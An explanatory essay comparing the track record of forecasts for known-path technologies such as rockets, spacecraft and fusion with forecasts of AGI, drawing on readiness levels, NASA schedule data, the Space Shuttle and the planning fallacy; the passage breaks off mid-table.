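# Are forecasts of technologies with a known engineering path more reliable than forecasts of AI?

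## What does it mean to know how to build a technology before it exists?

Technology forecasting tries to predict what people will be able to build, when, and how good it will be. It became a discipline after the Second World War, when the US government wanted to know which inventions would matter to its armed forces, and private companies adopted it widely in the 1960s and 1970s. Forecasters have applied it both to machines that engineers already know roughly how to build, and only have to do the work of building, and to technologies that require an idea nobody has had yet.

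The difference matters for artificial intelligence because people often discount AI timelines (estimates of when AI will reach some stated level) on the ground that AI has no blueprint. The technology analyst Benedict Evans made this argument in *Ways to think about AGI* in May 2024, comparing AI with the Apollo programme. Apollo's engineers had theories of gravity and of rockets, knew how far away the Moon was, and could calculate what would happen if they made the rocket 25% bigger. Nobody has an equivalent for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly all cognitive tasks. Evans argued that researchers did not know why large language models work so well, how much better they could get, or how far they had to go to reach AGI.

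Evans concluded only that nobody knows. Others argue that AGI is a long way off because it needs a "new paradigm". The blogger Scott Alexander describes this as a popular objection to worrying about AI in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026). He rejects the inference, since a missing idea can turn up soon as well as late. The dispute rests on an assumption that past forecasts were more reliable when people knew how to build the technology. We can check that against the record once the terms are clear.

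### Two machines that barely flew

A known-path technology works on an established principle, and engineers can list the remaining steps before they take them. The steps may be numerous and expensive, and some may go wrong. A breakthrough-dependent technology needs at least one idea that nobody can yet state. Most real projects fall somewhere between these two extremes.

Evans, in *Not even wrong*, compares two machines that both looked like expensive toys. The Wright Flyer of 1903 managed a couple of hundred metres. The Bell Rocket Belt, a jet pack of the early 1960s, kept its pilot in the air for 21 seconds. Nothing in physics ruled out a much better aeroplane than the Flyer, and Louis Blériot flew across the English Channel six years later. The belt burned almost a litre of fuel a second, so half an hour of flight would have taken nearly two tonnes, far more than a person could carry.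 Evans insists that this is not hindsight, because anyone could have done the sum in 1962. He is right about the belt, but the claim that the Flyer's route was obvious is easier to believe now than it was in 1903. Any comparison of this kind can go wrong by sorting technologies after the fact.

Some cases fall in between. Hiram Maxim, who tried to build a flying machine in the late nineteenth century, believed he had solved everything except the engine. Steam engines were too heavy for the power they gave, and he had no plan for getting a better one until the internal combustion engine came along. A technology is breakthrough-dependent even if only one part of the plan is missing. By contrast, Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, more or less guaranteed that pocket computers would become useful, so the sensible plan for the makers of early ones such as Apple's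 Newton was to work on something else for twenty years.

A known engineering path can also turn out to be incomplete. Evans suspected that machine learning had taken engineers perhaps 90% of the way to self-driving cars, and that the last 10% might need something new. Waymo's driverless taxis have since entered regular service in several American cities, so an approach that seems insufficient may only need more time.

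### NASA's readiness levels

Engineers have a standard scale for how mature a technology is. NASA introduced technology readiness levels (TRLs) in the 1980s with seven levels, and a 1995 white paper expanded the scale to nine, according to the National Academies. The table below condenses NASA's *Technology Readiness Levels (TRLs)*, which pairs each level with the evidence a project needs to complete it.

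| TRL | What exists | Evidence that completes the level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Basic principles, observed and reported | A peer-reviewed paper |
| 2 | A concept for using them, still speculative | A written account of feasibility and benefit |
| 3 | Proof of concept, by analysis and laboratory work | Results that confirm predictions of key parameters |
| 4 | A rough assembly of components, working in the laboratory | Tests that agree with predictions, and a definition of the relevant environment |
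| 5 | A better assembly, working in a simulated environment | Tests that agree with predictions, and a definition of what scaling up requires |
| 6 | A prototype that deals with the critical problems of scale | Tests that agree with predictions |
| 7 | A prototype in the real operating environment | Tests that agree with predictions |
| 8 | The finished system, qualified by testing | Tests that verify predictions |
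| 9 | The system in successful use | Results from actual missions |

The right-hand column is repetitive because, from level 3 to level 8, a project advances by showing that test results match the engineers' calculations. The levels therefore measure both how much hardware exists and how closely its behavior matches theory. Evans was referring to this match when he said Apollo had a theory of rockets. The scale is a poor fit for a technology that works well but whose performance nobody can calculate in advance.

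A technology's readiness level is only a rough guide to whether the path to building it is known. A technology at level 3 may have every remaining step written down, while one at level 6 may be stuck because nobody has had an idea it needs. If nobody has found the basic principle, the technology has not reached level 1.

A readiness level also means little until someone specifies what the technology is supposed to do. The Rocket Belt would have rated at least a 7 as a machine for flying 21 seconds, but as a machine for flying half an hour it never got beyond a bad concept. *AI Watch* (Martínez-Plumed, Caballero and colleagues, 2022), a study for the European Commission, found the same problem with AI. It plotted readiness against generality, the range of tasks and settings a system has to handle, and found narrow systems at the high levels and more general ones well below. The study predates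 ChatGPT, so its individual ratings are out of date, but its approach is still in use. *RAIL* (Vasquez, Terven and Garay-Jiménez, 2026) makes it a rule that a project claiming broad ability gets only the level its evidence supports for the broad claim. It adds that NASA's scale suits machinery that behaves the same way every time. A trained AI system can pass its laboratory tests and then get worse in use because the data are different there.

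### Four things to forecast

The National Research Council's *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) defines technology forecasting to include predictions of a technology's invention, timing, characteristics, performance, and speed of adoption. The most useful questions for comparing track records are whether the technology will exist at all, when it will arrive, what it will cost, and how well it will perform.

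Forecasts are often right about one aspect of a technology, such as whether it will exist, and wrong about another, such as when it will arrive or what it will cost. Someone who predicted in the early 1990s that people would carry computers in their pockets was right, but if they invested in Apple's Newton, they were badly wrong about when. A space telescope can do everything its designers promised but be finished years late and cost several times the original estimate, even though the same team may have forecast both its performance and its cost.

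Comparing rocket schedules with predictions of thinking machines may mean comparing answers to different questions. Hardly anyone doubts that a technology with a known engineering path can exist, and people argue about when it will arrive and how much it will cost. When a technology depends on a breakthrough, people often still disagree about whether it can exist at all, and a cost estimate would be close to meaningless.

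### How to score a forecast

The simplest measure is slip, the extra time a project took as a percentage of the time first estimated. If engineers planned to finish a spacecraft in four years and took five, it slipped by 25%. Dubos, Saleh and Braun (2007) calculated slip for 28 NASA programmes in *Technology Readiness Level, Schedule Risk and Slippage in Spacecraft Design*. They found that it was larger on average and varied more when the technology was less mature at the start.

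Bias and spread are separate faults. Bias is a tendency to miss in one direction. Suppose three projects, each with a ten-year plan, take 12, 13 and 14 years. The forecasts were three years too early on average, so a planner who knows this can add three years next time and be nearly right. Spread is how widely the outcomes scatter after correcting for bias. If the three projects take 4, 13 and 22 years, the forecasts are still three years too early on average, but adding three years to the next plan hardly helps. Spread is worse for a planner because no correction factor removes it.

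Calibration is the agreement between a forecaster's stated probabilities and how often the events happen. Of 100 events given a 70% chance, about 70 should occur; if only 45 do, the forecaster was overconfident. A well-calibrated forecast can still be uninformative. Someone who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning will be well calibrated, but their forecasts won't show which days are more likely to be wet. Measuring calibration also takes many settled questions, and there are none yet about AGI. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study from the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) add that good calibration on short-term, precise questions may not carry over to long-term, vague ones.

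A forecast's horizon is the time between when it is made and the date it concerns, so a forecast made in 2026 about 2036 has a ten-year horizon. An error of two years is tolerable at that horizon but far too large for a forecast only two years ahead. If we compare one field's two-year forecasts with another's thirty-year forecasts, any difference in accuracy mostly reflects the difference in horizon.

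Even with all these measures, old forecasts can be hard to score. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, reviewed 100 innovations that the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener had listed in the 1960s as likely by 2000. Judges rated about 45% of the forecasts as accurate. It is hard to tell whether that is a good result. Many of the entries were ambiguous, and nobody had asked other experts at the time how likely each innovation seemed, so there is no baseline for comparison.

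Forecasts for big engineering projects are often conditional, which makes them harder to score. For example, a laboratory might promise a fusion plant in twenty years if the government spends a stated sum every year. If the government does not spend the money, the lack of a plant does not show that the laboratory was wrong, and the forecast should not be scored. An unconditional forecast that there will be a plant by 2050 depends on politics as well as physics, and it is wrong if there is no plant by then, whatever the reason.

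The probability that a technology gets built if it is funded can be very different from the probability that it gets built at all. Suppose an engineer gives a plant an 80% chance with funding and 5% without, and the funding itself has a 25% chance. The unconditional probability is 0.25 × 0.80 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 24%. A newspaper that reports the 80% without the condition more than triples the probability, though the engineer made no mistake. Forecasters whose date has passed can also claim afterwards that the budget was too small, so the condition has to be written down beforehand, with a specific amount of funding. Whether partial funding meets the condition is still a judgement call.

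Sarma and colleagues want more conditional forecasts of AGI, because a government can't learn from a bare probability what its own choices would change. That is reasonable, but such forecasts work best when the cost of each step is known, and nobody knows how much it costs to produce a new idea.

### Five provisional placements

Rockets belong near the known-path end. Launching a satellite on a chemical rocket is a level 9 technology, though any new rocket will have less mature parts. The next generation of computer chips belongs there too, but the plan gets vaguer with each later generation.

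Fusion power is somewhere in the middle. The principle is established, and in a 2022 experiment a fusion reaction released more energy than the researchers had put into it. But *Fusion Energy* (2023), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), warns that a power plant will need new materials that can survive the conditions inside it. The US Department of Energy has begun to list the steps. According to GAO, the first part of the department's roadmap, from October 2025, sets out the actions needed to close the gaps in science and technology, and leaves the detailed timelines and metrics to a second part.

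Gauss Fusion, a German company, has graded the physics behind its own planned power plant. The plant is designed around a stellarator, a ring-shaped device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields from external coils. In *The fixed boundary plasma equilibrium basis for a one Gigawatt electric stellarator*, Lazerson, Coelho and colleagues (2026) put the heat and particle losses caused by collisions at level 6. They put plasma stability and the confinement of the fast helium nuclei that have to keep the plasma hot at level 5, and turbulence, which ultimately limits performance, at level 4. They think a stellarator that only produced as much fusion power as its heaters consumed would make headlines but would not reach level 7.

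How to combine those grades into one number is debatable. Vasquez and colleagues rate a system by its least mature essential part, which would make this one a 4 at best. Dubos and colleagues averaged the parts' grades, weighted by cost, and rounded down. An unweighted average of the grades here is about 5. Neither figure includes the breeding of tritium fuel, which the Gauss Fusion team counts among the immature systems that all fusion designs share.

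An unproved mathematical conjecture is at the breakthrough-dependent end of the spectrum, because listing the remaining steps of a proof in enough detail to follow them is very nearly the same as having the proof. Sometimes, however, mathematicians reduce a problem to a long but finite calculation, and the date of the solution then depends on computer time.

People will disagree about where AGI belongs on this scale. Sarma and colleagues find experts divided on whether larger versions of current systems, with incremental improvements, will be enough or whether AGI needs a new approach. The same division exists within Google's AI laboratory, DeepMind. The AI news site The Decoder reported in 2026 that DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis thinks AGI is possible within five years. Oriol Vinyals, who co-leads the company's Gemini models, said they are strong at code and mathematics but still can't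 learn from experience or produce real breakthroughs. His remark is consistent with either end of the scale. AGI has something like a path if engineers already know how to supply the missing abilities. Otherwise it is breakthrough-dependent, even if someone finds the necessary idea next year.

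## Why should a known path make a date easier to forecast?

The philosopher Karl Popper made the best-known argument that nobody can forecast a breakthrough. It appears in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories such as Marx's that claim to have found the laws of history and to know from them what must come next. McDonough (2021), in *Popper’s Argument against Spengler’s “Historicism”*, sets out its five steps:

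1. The growth of human knowledge has a strong influence on history.
2. Nobody can use rational or scientific methods to predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. So nobody can predict the future course of history.
4. So there can't be a theoretical history that works the way theoretical physics does.
5. So historicism, the search for such a theory, has an impossible aim and collapses.

The second step is the one that matters for technology. Popper found it convincing in itself, because if knowledge grows, we can't already have today what we will only find out tomorrow. A forecaster who predicted a future idea in full would have to state it, and then it would no longer be a future idea. Popper admitted that this was not a formal proof. In the preface, quoted in Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?*, he said he had a proof elsewhere that no scientist or calculating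 machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. He did not publish it until 1982.

Alasdair MacIntyre, another philosopher, illustrated the idea in *After Virtue* (1981). In his example, someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will soon invent the wheel. His friends ask what a wheel is, so he describes a disc that turns on an axle, and in describing it he invents it.

A known path should make a date easier to forecast because the ideas it needs already exist, so engineers can list the steps, estimate how long each will take and add up the estimates. If a technology depends on a breakthrough, they can't complete the list, because at least one step is unknown until someone makes the breakthrough.

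A known path doesn't remove every obstacle to prediction, though. The North American Anglican's *Secular Stories Part 3*, which summarises MacIntyre's book, gives three more reasons why human affairs are hard to predict. People can't foresee all their own decisions, they have to guess what others will do, as in a game, and small accidents can have large effects. All three apply to a rocket programme. Popper contrasted orderly, predictable clocks with disorderly, unpredictable clouds. A rocket is close to a clock, but the programme that builds it is more like a cloud, because it involves suppliers, budgets and elections.

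New ideas can also disrupt a plan that doesn't depend on them. McDonough gives the example of Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and the farming knowledge of his day, and could not foresee what people would later learn about producing food. Similarly, someone could find a shortcut for a thirty-year engineering project, or a cheaper alternative that makes the project pointless.

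### What the argument does not rule out

MacIntyre's example works because the forecast names the invention by its design. A Stone Age forecaster could have predicted, without inventing anything, that somebody would find an easier way to move heavy loads. Such forecasts are common. *Intuitive Prediction* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1977) mentions the date when someone will find an effective cure for leukaemia. To forecast that date, a person only needs to be able to recognise a cure, not to know how it will work. Kahneman and Tversky worried that there are few similar cases to learn from, which is a much weaker objection than Popper's.

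Scientists also tend to know a lot about what they are missing. Sturm (2019) argues in *Scientific innovation* that researchers can know where the gaps in their knowledge are, why they exist, and what is stopping anyone from filling them. This may be enough to judge whether a field is stuck or getting close, even when no one can yet state the missing idea.

Popper's argument also doesn't rule out forecasting the rate of discoveries. An agency that has funded cancer research for decades can't say what its scientists will discover next year, but it can look up how many useful results they produced in each of the past twenty years and expect a similar number. Popper himself said that some kinds of social prediction are still possible, such as economists' predictions of what will happen under stated conditions.

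So forecasters can put a date on an unknown idea if the range around the date is wide enough. The argument also gives no reason to expect the idea late rather than soon, which was Scott Alexander's point about new paradigms.

### Two paths that both average 20 years

A hypothetical example shows how much difference a list of steps could make. On path A, engineers have listed five steps that must happen one after another. They expect each step to take four years, so the whole project should take 20 years. Each step has a standard deviation of two years, which means a typical step will take about two years more or less than expected.

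The uncertainty in the total is smaller than five times the uncertainty in one step, because some steps will run late while others finish early. If the errors are independent, we square the standard deviations and add them, which gives 5 × 2² = 20. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of 20, or about 4.5 years. If the total follows a bell curve, 90% of outcomes fall within 1.645 standard deviations of the average, or between about 13 and 27 years.

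Real errors are unlikely to be independent, because the same team probably estimated all five steps and one budget cut could delay them all. If the errors correlate at 0.5, each of the ten pairs of steps adds 2 × 0.5 × 2 × 2 = 4 to the total variance, which rises from 20 to 60. The standard deviation becomes about 7.7 years and the 90% range about 7 to 33 years.

Path B needs one idea, and the technology arrives as soon as somebody has it. We can model the wait with a constant hazard, meaning the yearly chance of getting the idea stays the same however long people have already waited. If the average wait is 20 years, that chance is about 5% a year, and the probability that the idea has arrived by year *t* is 1 − e^(−*t*/20). The median wait is about 14 years, and the 90% range is about 1 to 60 years.

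| | Median | 90% range | Chance of arriving within 10 years | Chance of taking over 40 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Path A, independent errors | 20 years | 13 to 27 years | 1% | Almost zero |
| Path A, errors correlated at 0.5 | 20 years | 7 to 33 years | 10% | 0.5% |
| Path B | 14 years | 1 to 60 years | 39% | 14% |

Path B's range is about four times as wide as path A's if the errors are independent, and more than twice as wide if they are correlated. Even if every step on path A ran late or early together, its range would only be about 4 to 36 years.

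In the table, the breakthrough-dependent technology is also much more likely to arrive in the first ten years. Someone who ignores a technology for a decade because it "needs a breakthrough" takes a 39% risk that it will arrive in that time, compared with at most 10% for the technology with a plan.

The two forecasts also change differently over time. Suppose the first three steps on path A take 12 years, as the engineers expected. Two steps remain, and with independent errors the 90% range for the remaining time is about 3 to 13 years. On path B, after 12 years without the idea, the average remaining wait is still 20 years and the range is still 1 to 60, because nobody has made any progress that would change the forecast.

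I have been kind to path B in one respect, because nobody actually knows the average wait for an idea that nobody has had.

A forecaster might think the average wait is equally likely to be 10 years or 30. The overall average is still 20 years, but the top of the range rises from 60 years to about 69. If 20 years then pass without the idea, the 30-year average looks more likely, and the expected remaining wait rises to about 26 years.

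Assuming a constant yearly chance of a breakthrough is also a simplification. Sturm argues that scientific innovation is neither blind chance nor inevitable, because scientists work deliberately on the obstacles they can see. If so, the yearly chance should rise as they learn what is blocking them, and fall if they run out of things to try. Having the idea may not end the wait either, because a technology that needs a breakthrough usually needs a path A afterwards. Sturm describes how the German scholar Johann Gottlob Krüger proposed psychological experiments in 1756, but psychologists only began to set up laboratories in 1879.

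### Why a narrow range can still be wrong

The engineers on path A can do all this arithmetic correctly and still be badly wrong, because it only covers the steps on their list. Suppose the project really has seven steps, and the two they missed take as long as the others. The project would then take 28 years on average. The engineers are 90% sure they will finish in 13 to 27 years, but more than half the time they would take more than 27 years.

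People tend to underestimate how long a project will take, a bias Kahneman and Tversky called the planning fallacy. They noted that scientists and writers are notorious for it, even after years of missing their own deadlines. They also noted that other researchers had found a similar bias in engineers' estimates of repair times for power stations. Wishful thinking explains some of it, but people often underestimate even when they are penalized for doing so.

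Their explanation was that planners take an "internal" approach and think about the parts of the project in front of them. A building will be finished on time if the materials arrive, nobody strikes and the weather is normal. Each of these is likely, so the plan looks safe. No planner would list any one possible delay as a step in the project, but if 20 things each have an independent 5% chance of delaying it, the chance that at least one will happen is 64%.

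Adding extra time to an estimate helps less than one might expect. Kahneman and Tversky thought that people start from the original estimate and don't move far enough from it. They recommended an "external" approach, in which the planner asks how long such projects usually take instead of what could go wrong. If similar plans have run 40% over, the engineers on path A should change their estimate from 20 years to 28, without needing to know what the two missing steps are.

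This works across different technologies if the planner compares percentage overruns. A space telescope and a nuclear reactor differ greatly in cost and schedule, but the percentage by which each overran depends on how realistic its planners were, and planners everywhere make similar mistakes.

A team will naturally say that its own project is better run than most. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a way to give such claims limited weight. The forecaster estimates the correlation between people's predictions and outcomes, then moves the team's estimate towards the average for similar projects. The lower the correlation, the further the estimate moves. If the average overrun is 40%, the team expects 10%, and the correlation is 0.3, the corrected estimate keeps only 0.3 of the 30-point difference. That makes it 31%, and the 20-year plan becomes about 26 years. The forecast range should stay almost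 as wide as the range for similar projects as a whole. Under standard assumptions, even a correlation of 0.4 makes it only 8% narrower. Kahneman and Tversky had tried out these methods but had not tested them systematically.

People are also too sure of their ranges. In the studies that Kahneman and Tversky cited, people gave ranges that they were 98% sure contained the right answer, but the answer typically fell outside them more than 25% of the time, instead of about 2%. The problem was worse when people knew less. The true distance from London to Tel Aviv fell outside 15% of people's ranges. The distance from New Delhi to Peking, which is about as far, fell outside 28%, even though people had given wider ranges. Weather forecasters did much better with the next day's temperature, because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether they were right.

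If the pattern found in estimates of distances between cities also holds for technologies, people who forecast breakthroughs will give wider ranges than engineers do, but their ranges will be too narrow by a larger margin. Engineers can at least compare their plans with other planned projects.

A known path should reduce the spread of forecasts, but there is no reason to think it removes bias, and it could even make bias worse. Kahneman and Tversky warned that knowing a case in detail makes it seem unique, so people pay less attention to what happened in similar cases. The engineers who wrote a project's list of steps know it in more detail than anyone else, so they may be especially prone to this mistake. Planners can correct for this bias only if someone has kept a record of how earlier projects turned out.

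### When several routes lead to the same goal

The planning fallacy makes forecasters too optimistic, but the essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Technology Forecasting* that critics of a technology are often too pessimistic. They assume that every step of a plan has to work, find a weak step, and conclude that the technology will fail. But engineers can replace that step, work around it, or build something else that does the same job. The Wright brothers' machine would never fly like a bird, but a critic would have been wrong to conclude from this that people would never fly, since balloons, propellers, jets and rockets all turned out to work.

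A plan is much more likely to succeed if its steps have alternatives. A plan with five necessary steps, each with an 80% chance of working, has a 33% chance of success. If every step has a second method that is equally good and fails independently of the first, the chance rises to 82%. Branwen points out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, and the Apollo programme both worked on several methods at once, since only one had to succeed.

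The same reasoning applies to missing ideas. If any one of three unknown ideas would be enough, and each has an average wait of 20 years, the first will arrive in less than seven years on average. The 90% range is from about four months to 20 years, which is narrower than path A's range with correlated errors. So a technology with no known path could, in principle, be easier to date than one with a plan, if enough different ideas would each make it work.

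How the forecaster describes the goal also matters. Evans's calculation about the Rocket Belt ruled out a long flight on that fuel, but it didn't rule out a different wearable flying machine.

Branwen accepts that some technologies have a real bottleneck. A law of physics may rule out the goal, or every route may depend on the same difficult step. He compares two proposed ways of producing a human genome to order. Selecting embryos over many generations in the laboratory requires biologists to turn stem cells into eggs and sperm and back again, and there is probably only one good way to do that. Building the genome from scratch can use any of several chemical methods, so he bets on building it, even though embryo selection had a head start. Fusion has several competing reactor designs, but all those that burn tritium have to breed it, so only a design that runs on a different fuel would avoid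 that step.

His argument supports the claim that something will probably happen better than it supports a particular date. He suggests extrapolating a technology's past progress by 20 years and calls that "a minor error of timing" in the grand scheme of things, but it is not minor to a government deciding what to do this decade. The Manhattan Project and Apollo also had far more money than most projects, and their engineers could name the alternatives before they started. When an idea is missing, nobody can count the routes to it. In this example, the average wait is 20 years if there is one route and two years if there are ten.

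## Do rockets and spacecraft arrive when forecast?

Most spacecraft arrive late, and the less mature their technology is at the start, the later they tend to be. Dubos and colleagues grouped their 28 NASA programmes by technology readiness level (TRL) at the start and measured how far each programme overran its first estimated duration, as a fraction of that estimate. They then fitted one curve to the average overrun at each level and another to the largest.

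| TRL at the start | Average slip | Average slip on the fitted curve | Worst slip on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 78% | 88% | 209% |
| 5 | 57% | 50% | 118% |
| 6 | 20% | 29% | 67% |
| 7 | 19% | 16% | 38% |
| 8 | 7% | 9% | 21% |

The curve for the average slip is 8.29 × e^(−0.56 × TRL), where TRL is the technology readiness level. It gives an expected slip of 88% at level 4, and each extra level cuts that by about 43%. The worst-case curve is about two and a half times as high but falls at almost the same rate, so bias and spread shrank together as the technology matured.

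A spacecraft with a six-year plan should take about six and a half years on average, and a little over seven at worst, if it starts at level 8. If it starts at level 4, the average is nearly 11 years and the worst case is more than 18. A planner can add five years to correct for the average delay at level 4, but the worst case is still more than seven years beyond that, which is longer than the original plan.

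Dubos and colleagues also calculated how much extra time a manager should allow to have an 80% chance of finishing within the extended schedule. At level 6, they calculated 43%. Their method gives about 132% at level 4 and 14% at level 8. These figures assume that slips follow a bell curve, because 28 programmes are too few to show the real distribution. Each level had only about six programmes, so one very late project could change an average a lot.

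At every level, at least one programme finished almost exactly on time. This surprised the researchers for levels 4 and 5. They suspected that the planners of those programmes had included spare time in their first estimates, but they had no data to check this.

No programme in the sample started below level 4, where a rough assembly of components already works in the laboratory. The study therefore compares known-path technologies at different levels of maturity. Extending the curve down to level 1 would give an average slip of about 470%, but there is no evidence that the curve continues that far. The sample also can't include programmes that never finished, because the formula requires a final duration.

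### How much can one number explain?

Dubos and colleagues reported that the average curve explained 94% of the variation (an R² of 94%), but this overstates the fit. Conrow (2011), in *Technology Readiness Levels and Space Program Schedule Change*, examined the same 28 programmes and disputed the result. According to El-Khoury and Kenley (2014), in *An Assumptions-Based Framework for TRL-Based Cost and Schedule Models*, Conrow's own regression of schedule change gave an R² of only 26%. When he repeated the original calculations with a correction for the small number of data points, he got R² values of 52% and 2%.

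The 94% is so high partly because the researchers fitted their curve to five averages. Averaging several programmes hides how much they differ, which is what matters to someone planning a single spacecraft.

Conrow also objected to doing arithmetic with TRLs. The levels are ranks, and NASA could have called them A to I without losing any information. The step from 4 to 5 may not be the same size as the step from 7 to 8, so the average level of several parts has no clear meaning. El-Khoury and Kenley add that a TRL records what engineers have already done, whereas the schedule depends on what they still have to do. A technology at level 6 can need longer and more expensive development than another at level 2.

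These are good objections to the curve, but average slip fell at every step from level 4 to level 8 whether or not the curve is right. Studies of weapons found a similar pattern. *Empirical Assessment of Technology and Design Parameters on the Schedule and Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and Mazzuchi, 2012) applied the same method to 32 American weapon systems and found that both delays and cost growth were related to the maturity of the technology. Conrow then joined the team for a fuller analysis, *The Relationship of Technology and Design Maturity to DoD Weapon System Cost* (Katz, Sarkani and colleagues, 2015), which found that mature technology reduced delays but made no difference to cost growth. More complete engineering drawings reduced both.

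Maturity helps predict delay, but only modestly. If Conrow's 26% is about right, roughly three quarters of the variation between programmes has other causes.

El-Khoury and Kenley used different records, covering 19 aeronautical technologies that NASA had developed. The standard deviation of the time remaining until level 9 was more than 10 years for technologies at level 5 or below, and 5.6 years for those at level 6. Most of that drop comes from tiltrotor aircraft, which take off like helicopters and fly like aeroplanes. They took 22 years to get from level 5 to level 6, and none of the other technologies took more than six years. The drop may therefore be weak support for the common advice to wait for level 6 or 7 before committing to a product.

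El-Khoury and Kenley found that technologies that moved quickly through the first few levels tended to keep moving quickly up to level 5. After level 6, early speed did not predict how long the remaining steps would take. They suggest that this is because the technology then passes from a research laboratory to the people who have to build a working system. A forecaster who extrapolates from fast laboratory progress may therefore be badly wrong about when the product will be ready.

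### NASA's projects in 2026

GAO, the US government's auditor, checks NASA's largest projects against their original plans every year. GAO's *NASA* (2026) covers 18 projects in development, which together were 14 years late and $4.7 billion over budget. The average delay was about nine months, which seems modest for spacecraft.

The average is misleading because four projects account for almost all of the delay. Twelve of the 18 were still on their original dates, but none of the twelve had finished, and NASA had cancelled, stopped or paused four of them. Projects that set their schedules recently have had little time to fall behind. The four projects that finished are a better test of the forecasts. The table shows them with two capsules that carry astronauts to the International Space Station, which GAO lists separately because they never had a formal baseline.

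| Project | Original date | Actual or latest date | Delay | Cost growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMAP, a probe studying the solar wind | December 2025 | September 2025 | 3 months early | 0% |
| NISAR, a radar satellite built with India | September 2022 | July 2025 | 2 years 10 months | 35% |
| Orion, a crew capsule for Moon missions | April 2023 | April 2026 | 3 years | 31% |
| Low Boom Flight Demonstrator, a quiet supersonic aeroplane | January 2022 | October 2025 | 3 years 9 months | 55% |
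| SpaceX's space station capsule | April 2017 | November 2020 | 3 years 7 months | 6% |
| Boeing's space station capsule | August 2017 | Autumn 2026 | About 9 years | 8% |

The last two rows are almost a controlled experiment. NASA hired SpaceX and Boeing in September 2014 to do the same job, and people had been flying in capsules since 1961. SpaceX's schedule slipped by about 140%, while Boeing's had slipped by more than 300% when GAO published its assessment, and Boeing still hadn't finished. NASA could not have predicted from the readiness of capsules in general which company would be so much later. NASA's costs rose by less than 10% in both cases because the contracts had fixed prices, so Boeing had to absorb most of its overrun.

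Some of the delays had little to do with technology. NISAR had to wait while Indian engineers investigated why a different mission had failed, to make sure NISAR's rocket didn't have the same fault. Other steps take a long time however good the engineers' ideas are. NASA's solar electric thrusters, which were four years behind, need three and a half years of continuous life testing.

An agency can also make a delay look smaller by adopting a new baseline. NISAR was 34 months late against its first plan but only nine against the revised one. The first date is the better one for comparing track records, since people used it to decide whether to start the project.

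Cost overruns are even more concentrated than delays. GAO's *NASA* (2025) covers 53 large projects that had finished development or were close to finishing since 2009. Thirty kept development costs within 15% of the original estimate. Three projects in Artemis, NASA's programme to return people to the Moon, accounted for nearly $7 billion of overruns, almost half the total for all 53. The cost of a typical NASA project is therefore fairly predictable, but a budget for the whole agency depends on a few huge projects whose costs are hard to predict.

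### The Space Shuttle

The largest errors in spaceflight forecasting were about how often the Space Shuttle would fly and what each flight would cost. Early enthusiasts thought it would operate like an airliner. In 1970 Max Hunter of the aerospace company Lockheed proposed 95 flights a year at about $350,000 each, according to the National Space Society's *The Space Shuttle Decision*.

NASA's official plan was more cautious. In 1972, NASA's *Space Shuttle* predicted that development would take six years and cost about $5.5 billion, with astronauts in orbit in 1978 and full operation before 1980. The first crew reached orbit in April 1981. That took about 35% longer than forecast, counting to the end of 1978, which is quite good for a new kind of spacecraft.

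NASA's forecast of the number of flights was much worse. GAO's 1973 report *Analysis of Cost Estimates for the Space Shuttle and Two Alternate Programs* records that NASA planned 581 flights over the twelve years from 1979 to 1990, or about 48 a year. By the end of 1990 the Shuttle had flown 38 times, and it never made more than nine flights in a year.

The case for building the Shuttle depended on the number of flights. In March 1972, NASA estimated that the programme would cost $43.1 billion with the Shuttle and $48.3 billion with existing rockets, a saving of $5.2 billion. A year later, NASA raised the number of flights to 779, and the estimated saving rose to $16 billion. A reusable vehicle costs a lot to develop and maintain, so it compares better with existing rockets the more often it flies. NASA's planners therefore had a strong reason to believe in a high flight rate.

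Even critics who challenged the Shuttle's budget accepted NASA's forecast of the number of flights. An article in Washington Monthly, written before the Shuttle flew, argued that the true cost would be at least $32.5 billion instead of the advertised $5.1 billion. But it allowed $5.8 billion for launches at $10 million each, which implies 580 flights.

When the Shuttle retired, the policy researcher Roger Pielke recalled in Michigan Public's *Shuttle legacy grand though not what was planned* (2011) that NASA had promised a marginal cost of something like $15 million per launch, and he put the actual average at about $1.5 billion. The hundredfold difference overstates the error, because marginal cost is only the cost of adding one more flight, while the average includes the Shuttle's development and the people and buildings that NASA had to pay for whether it flew or not. Prices had also risen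 several times over.

GAO's *Space Transportation* (1993) allows a fairer comparison. NASA estimated that cancelling one flight in 1993 would save $44.4 million. With inflation, the $15 million promised in the early 1970s was equivalent to about $50 million by then. The forecast of marginal cost was therefore roughly right, at least on NASA's narrow definition, which counted only staff and materials it could add or remove temporarily.

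NASA's forecasts of the average cost of operating a Shuttle flight were far too low. In 1976 NASA projected $16.1 million for a standard mission, in 1975 dollars, according to GAO (1982). By September 1980, before the Shuttle had flown, the projection had risen by 73% to $27.9 million. Consumer prices rose about 2.7 times between 1975 and 1993, so the two projections equal about $43 million and $75 million in 1993 dollars. The actual average in 1993 was $413.5 million, nearly ten times the 1976 projection, and that excludes $30.2 billion of past development spending.

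We can estimate how much of that error came from the flight rate. Of the $413.5 million, $44.4 million was marginal cost and $369.1 million was each flight's share of the fixed costs. At eight flights a year, about the rate at the time, fixed costs came to nearly $3 billion. Spread over 48 flights, they would have been about $62 million per flight, for an average cost of about $106 million. So the low flight rate multiplied the average cost by about four, and other mistakes multiplied it by about two and a half. This overstates the effect of the flight rate, because 48 flights a year would have needed more orbiters and staff, which would have raised the fixed costs.

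### Rockets since the Shuttle

Later rockets have also missed their forecast dates, whether governments or private companies built them. For the slips below, the forecast period runs from the announcement or approval to the end of the forecast year, which is the most generous reading of the forecast.

| Rocket | When the forecast was made | Forecast first flight | Actual first flight | Slip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
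| Space Launch System (NASA) | October 2010 | 2016 | November 2022 | About 95% |
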